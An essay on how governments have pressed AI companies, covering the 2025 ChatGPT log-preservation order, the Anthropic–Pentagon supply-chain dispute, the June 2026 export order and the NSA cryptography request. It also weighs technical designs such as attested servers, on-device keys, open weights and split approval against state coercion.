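Like the bank, a company that runs an AI model has to read what customers send to answer them. Governments also take an interest in its decisions for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Since 2025, American judges and officials have intervened in decisions about how long a chatbot company keeps conversations, what an army may do with a model, who may use one, and what research a laboratory should pursue.

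### Why end-to-end encryption does not carry over

Suppose Larkpost adds an AI assistant that summarises long conversations. Ana and Ben's messages still travel encrypted. But when Ana asks for a summary, perhaps without Ben knowing, her phone sends the decrypted conversation to a server that runs the model. That connection is encrypted too, but the server has to decrypt the text because the model calculates with the words themselves. Whoever runs the server can store the text, and a court can order them to.

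Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*, apply the standard that nobody except the sender and recipients should learn anything about a message, even its first letter. A summary on Larkpost's server fails this standard, just as a full copy would. They recommend running the model on the user's own device where possible. Otherwise, no third party should be able to see or use the content, and the provider should use it only to fulfil that user's requests. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but it is still far too slow for large models.

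An AI provider usually controls three other things:

- the weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves;
- the usage rules, which customers accept by contract;
- availability, since a customer who reaches the model over the internet has no copy of it.

In *Locked Down*, an essay on AI policy, Leicht argues that states failed to contain encryption in the 1990s because the technology was so hard to grasp, and that AI is easier to control because it needs centralised infrastructure, a lot of capital and the government's goodwill. Premise 2, that every protection has dependencies within some state's reach, is therefore better supported for AI than it was for PGP.

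### The order to keep deleted chats

The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including deleted chats, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. The publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around their paywalls would delete the evidence. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

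OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already set aside. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

Private companies asked for this order, so it is a borderline case of state coercion. It still matters for surveillance because police with a warrant can ask for anything a company has been made to keep.

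A technical measure could have changed the result, and for some customers one did. OpenAI said the order did not affect businesses that used its programming interface under a "zero data retention" agreement, because it never stored their prompts or answers. Like Signal's claim to hold no data, this defense has a weakness, because a court might order a company to start recording. Ordinary users wanted their chat history on several devices, so OpenAI stored it in a form it could read. If only users' devices had held the keys, OpenAI could have preserved only scrambled text, which would become useless once a user deleted the key. In November 2025 the company said it planned to add such encryption.

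### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two restrictions

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was about usage rules. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account. The Department had used a special version of Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

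In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law predated AI's current capabilities. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with sabotage in mind. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

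After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March under two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
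| Statute | A 2010 law on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reasoning | Unlawful retaliation for criticism, with no evidence of likely sabotage | The 2018 law covers a supplier that can limit what its product does, whatever its motive |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected a government appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

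The two courts treated Anthropic's claim that it could not interfere with a delivered model very differently. A Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that once it delivers a model, it cannot see the Department's prompts, change the model or shut it down, and that the Department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. Judge Lin noted that the government had backed away from its claim about hidden access. She found that its remaining complaint was about "trust" and rested on Anthropic's criticism of the Department in the press.

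The Washington judges looked beyond the delivered copy to future versions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion, they replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is the update problem again, because Anthropic had given up control of the delivered copy, just as Larkpost gives up its users' keys, but still made the next version.

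No technical measure would have settled this dispute in Anthropic's favour. The two restrictions were only contractual, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically. Training the model to refuse such work would have made the restrictions harder to ignore, but it would also have given the Pentagon a better reason to fear refusals during an operation. Handing over the means to train new versions would have removed that fear, but Anthropic would have lost any say over how those versions were used. The government could also hurt Anthropic without touching the software, by scaring off its customers.

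The law helped only partly. After the California ruling, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported. The second designation remains in force while the appeals court considers the request for a rehearing, which was still pending in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

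### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government has not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, so the public knows it mainly through Anthropic's description. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, Anthropic's own foreign employees.

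Anthropic turned both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, although the order did not require a general shutdown. According to Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported to the government. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls (post reproduced in Willison, 2026), and access began to return the next day.

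The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider controls that check users' nationality. Such checks might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, although foreign customers would still have lost access. Anthropic would also have needed proof of citizenship from each user, including the staff of its business customers, and anyone with a subpoena could then have obtained those records.

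A different kind of technical measure, classifiers that detect dangerous requests so that the model can refuse them, may have mattered more. Leicht writes that the administration accepted Fable 5 only after long negotiations over its classifiers. These safeguards worked by reassuring officials, which is the opposite of what a technical protection against the state is supposed to do. They did little for Anthropic until officials were willing to look at them.

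### The request about cryptography research

In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, which the companies had reported to the government.

The companies replied on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

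This was a request, like the call from Senator Lieberman's staff to Amazon about WikiLeaks, so there is no order for a judge to review. It came six months after the export order showed both companies what could happen to a developer that displeased the government. Whether the request amounts to coercion depends on what officials said in private.

The agency had a good reason to ask, since publishing a working attack could expose banks and hospitals before they could replace their encryption. But its work also includes breaking codes, so it might benefit from knowing about a flaw that others don't know about. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories are likely to make the same discoveries.

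No design could have made the companies unable to comply, because a laboratory can always stop its own work. The only irreversible step they could have taken was publishing the findings, which would have harmed the people that encryption protects.

### Attested hardware and public logs

The most developed technical answer to the problem of readable text is to process it on computers that the provider itself cannot look inside. Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Simplified, it works as follows:

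1. Apple lists the hash of every version of the server software in a public log, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect.
2. A secure chip in each server signs a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software the server is running.
3. The user's phone checks the attestation against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with approved software can read it.
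4. The server answers and keeps nothing. The software has no remote login through which an administrator could look at requests.
5. Another company relays the request and hides the phone's internet address, so Apple cannot easily steer one person's requests to a doctored server.

If OpenAI had worked this way and kept users' chat histories under keys on their devices, it would have had very little to preserve under the 2025 order. A government would have to demand new server software, and the log would show that the software existed, as release logs do for apps.

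Apple still makes the chips, signs the server software and writes the phone software that checks it, so a public law could require Apple to log a version of the server software that keeps copies. Attackers can also break the hardware protections. TEE.fail, an attack that researchers published in October 2025, extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server chips with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which the provider has and police can get with a search warrant. Apple uses its own chips, which the researchers did not test.

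A provider that cannot read requests also finds it harder to notice someone planning an attack. It can run its classifiers inside the protected servers, but its staff could not examine a suspicious conversation without an exception to the design. Officials who worry about jailbreaks would probably want that exception.

Attestation might also have addressed part of the Pentagon's complaint, since it can prove that the model in use is the one that passed testing, though not how the next version will behave.

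### Keys or models on the user's device

Encryption keys kept on the user's device protect stored conversations but not the one in progress, because the server must have readable text while it runs the model. Running the whole model on the device avoids this, but large models don't fit. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a good phone, while one with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes.

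People who need a large model must still trust a server. The company that supplies a phone's software can also change what runs on the phone, just as the maker of a messaging app can change the app.

### Openly released weights

Publishing a model's weights removes more of the developer's control than any other design. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot monitor them, change their copy or take it back. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the June order could not have reached copies that people had already downloaded. But the company might have faced prosecution for the release, as the developers of Tornado Cash did for their software.

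Open weights are the worst choice for a developer that wants to limit what a state does with its model. If Claude's weights had been open, the Pentagon could have downloaded the model and used it for anything, without asking Anthropic or signing a contract. Criminals could have downloaded it too, and they can train the safeguards out of an open model, as Leicht notes.

Users of open models also depend on others. Most rent computers to run the models, and Leicht expects the government to discourage their use through purchasing rules and quiet pressure on cloud companies. This is easier to justify because the leading open models are Chinese. Open models also become outdated, and users then depend on a well-funded developer to release a better one.

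### Approval split among several parties

A developer could also require several parties to approve any use or change of its weights. Anthropic already requires two people to authorise access to its weights, but that does not protect against a government that can give orders to the whole company.

Outside key holders in several countries would be harder to coerce. But in June the government wanted to stop a service, and the more key holders the threshold rule requires to approve a service, the easier it is to stop. The data centres would also remain within some state's reach. Giving foreign key holders access to the model would have conflicted with the order, which prohibited access by foreigners. Shared approval could protect better against a demand to retrain a model without its restrictions, because the company could no longer agree to that alone.

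| Design | What the provider can no longer do | Dependency that remains | Cases it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware with public logs | Read or keep requests unnoticed | Chip maker, signing keys, the software that checks the log | The 2025 order, if it also protected stored history |
| Keys on the device | Read stored chats | The server that runs the model; app updates | The 2025 order |
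| Open weights | Withdraw, monitor or restrict the model | Cloud companies, chips, whoever makes the next model | The June order, for copies already downloaded |
| Split approval | Change or release the model alone | Data centres, and enough of the key holders | Probably none |

Most of these designs protect what users write. In three of the four cases the government wanted something else, and the outcome depended on law, negotiation and the company's willingness to lose business.

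### Who should decide how powerful models are used

Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other suppliers and that none would "hold any veto power" over it. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, makes the argument more carefully. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks it cannot expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president.

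This is a strong argument about who commands an army, and Anthropic does not dispute that point. Amodei wrote in February that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also offered to help it switch suppliers. One supplier's refusal is hardly a veto when there are many others, though it would come closer to one if that supplier were far ahead or if all of them imposed the same limits.

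The government can also decide in secret what counts as "lawful". A secret court treated the phone records programme as lawful for seven years. A company that promises to permit every lawful use therefore accepts whatever the government's lawyers decide in private, at least until somebody can challenge them.

Those who want limits on government power worry most about how officials exercise it. Leicht expects governments to take control of advanced AI and considers many of their reasons sound. He objects to their doing so through informal requests that companies dare not refuse. Besides the June order, he says, officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to an earlier security program and told OpenAI to delay a group of models. A 2026 executive order set out a "voluntary" arrangement for the government to see new models before their release, but the White House has refused to publish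 the details. Leicht proposes several checks:

- a statute, such as the FRONTIER Act sponsored by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, so that Congress and not only the president sets the rules;
- independent evaluators, so that the intelligence agencies are not the only people who can judge whether a model is dangerous;
- a lasting role for civilian agencies, whose work Congress can oversee more easily;
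- protection for whistleblowers, including those who work on government projects inside AI companies.

He concedes that none of this would stop a determined government. Evaluators are also vulnerable because they depend on AI developers for access to the models and could themselves come under pressure from officials.

Anthropic's position in June was closer to the government's than its lawsuits might suggest. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would limit officials by making them give reasons that a court could examine. It would also make their orders harder to challenge, since a company that had called for the process would find it hard to object to a decision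 against it.

Judges agree less about whether the government may punish a company that will not sell on its terms. Judge Lin held that the Department may choose any supplier it likes but may not punish one for its opinions. The majority in Washington thought the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. As Bot Mutiny reports, Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the government's demands and being designated a threat. She thought the 2018 law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

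Congress could establish in one sentence that a restriction a supplier states openly in its contract is not a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could still buy from another supplier, but it could no longer drive a reluctant one out of its contractors' work. A future defence secretary who depended on a single AI company would probably ask for that power back.
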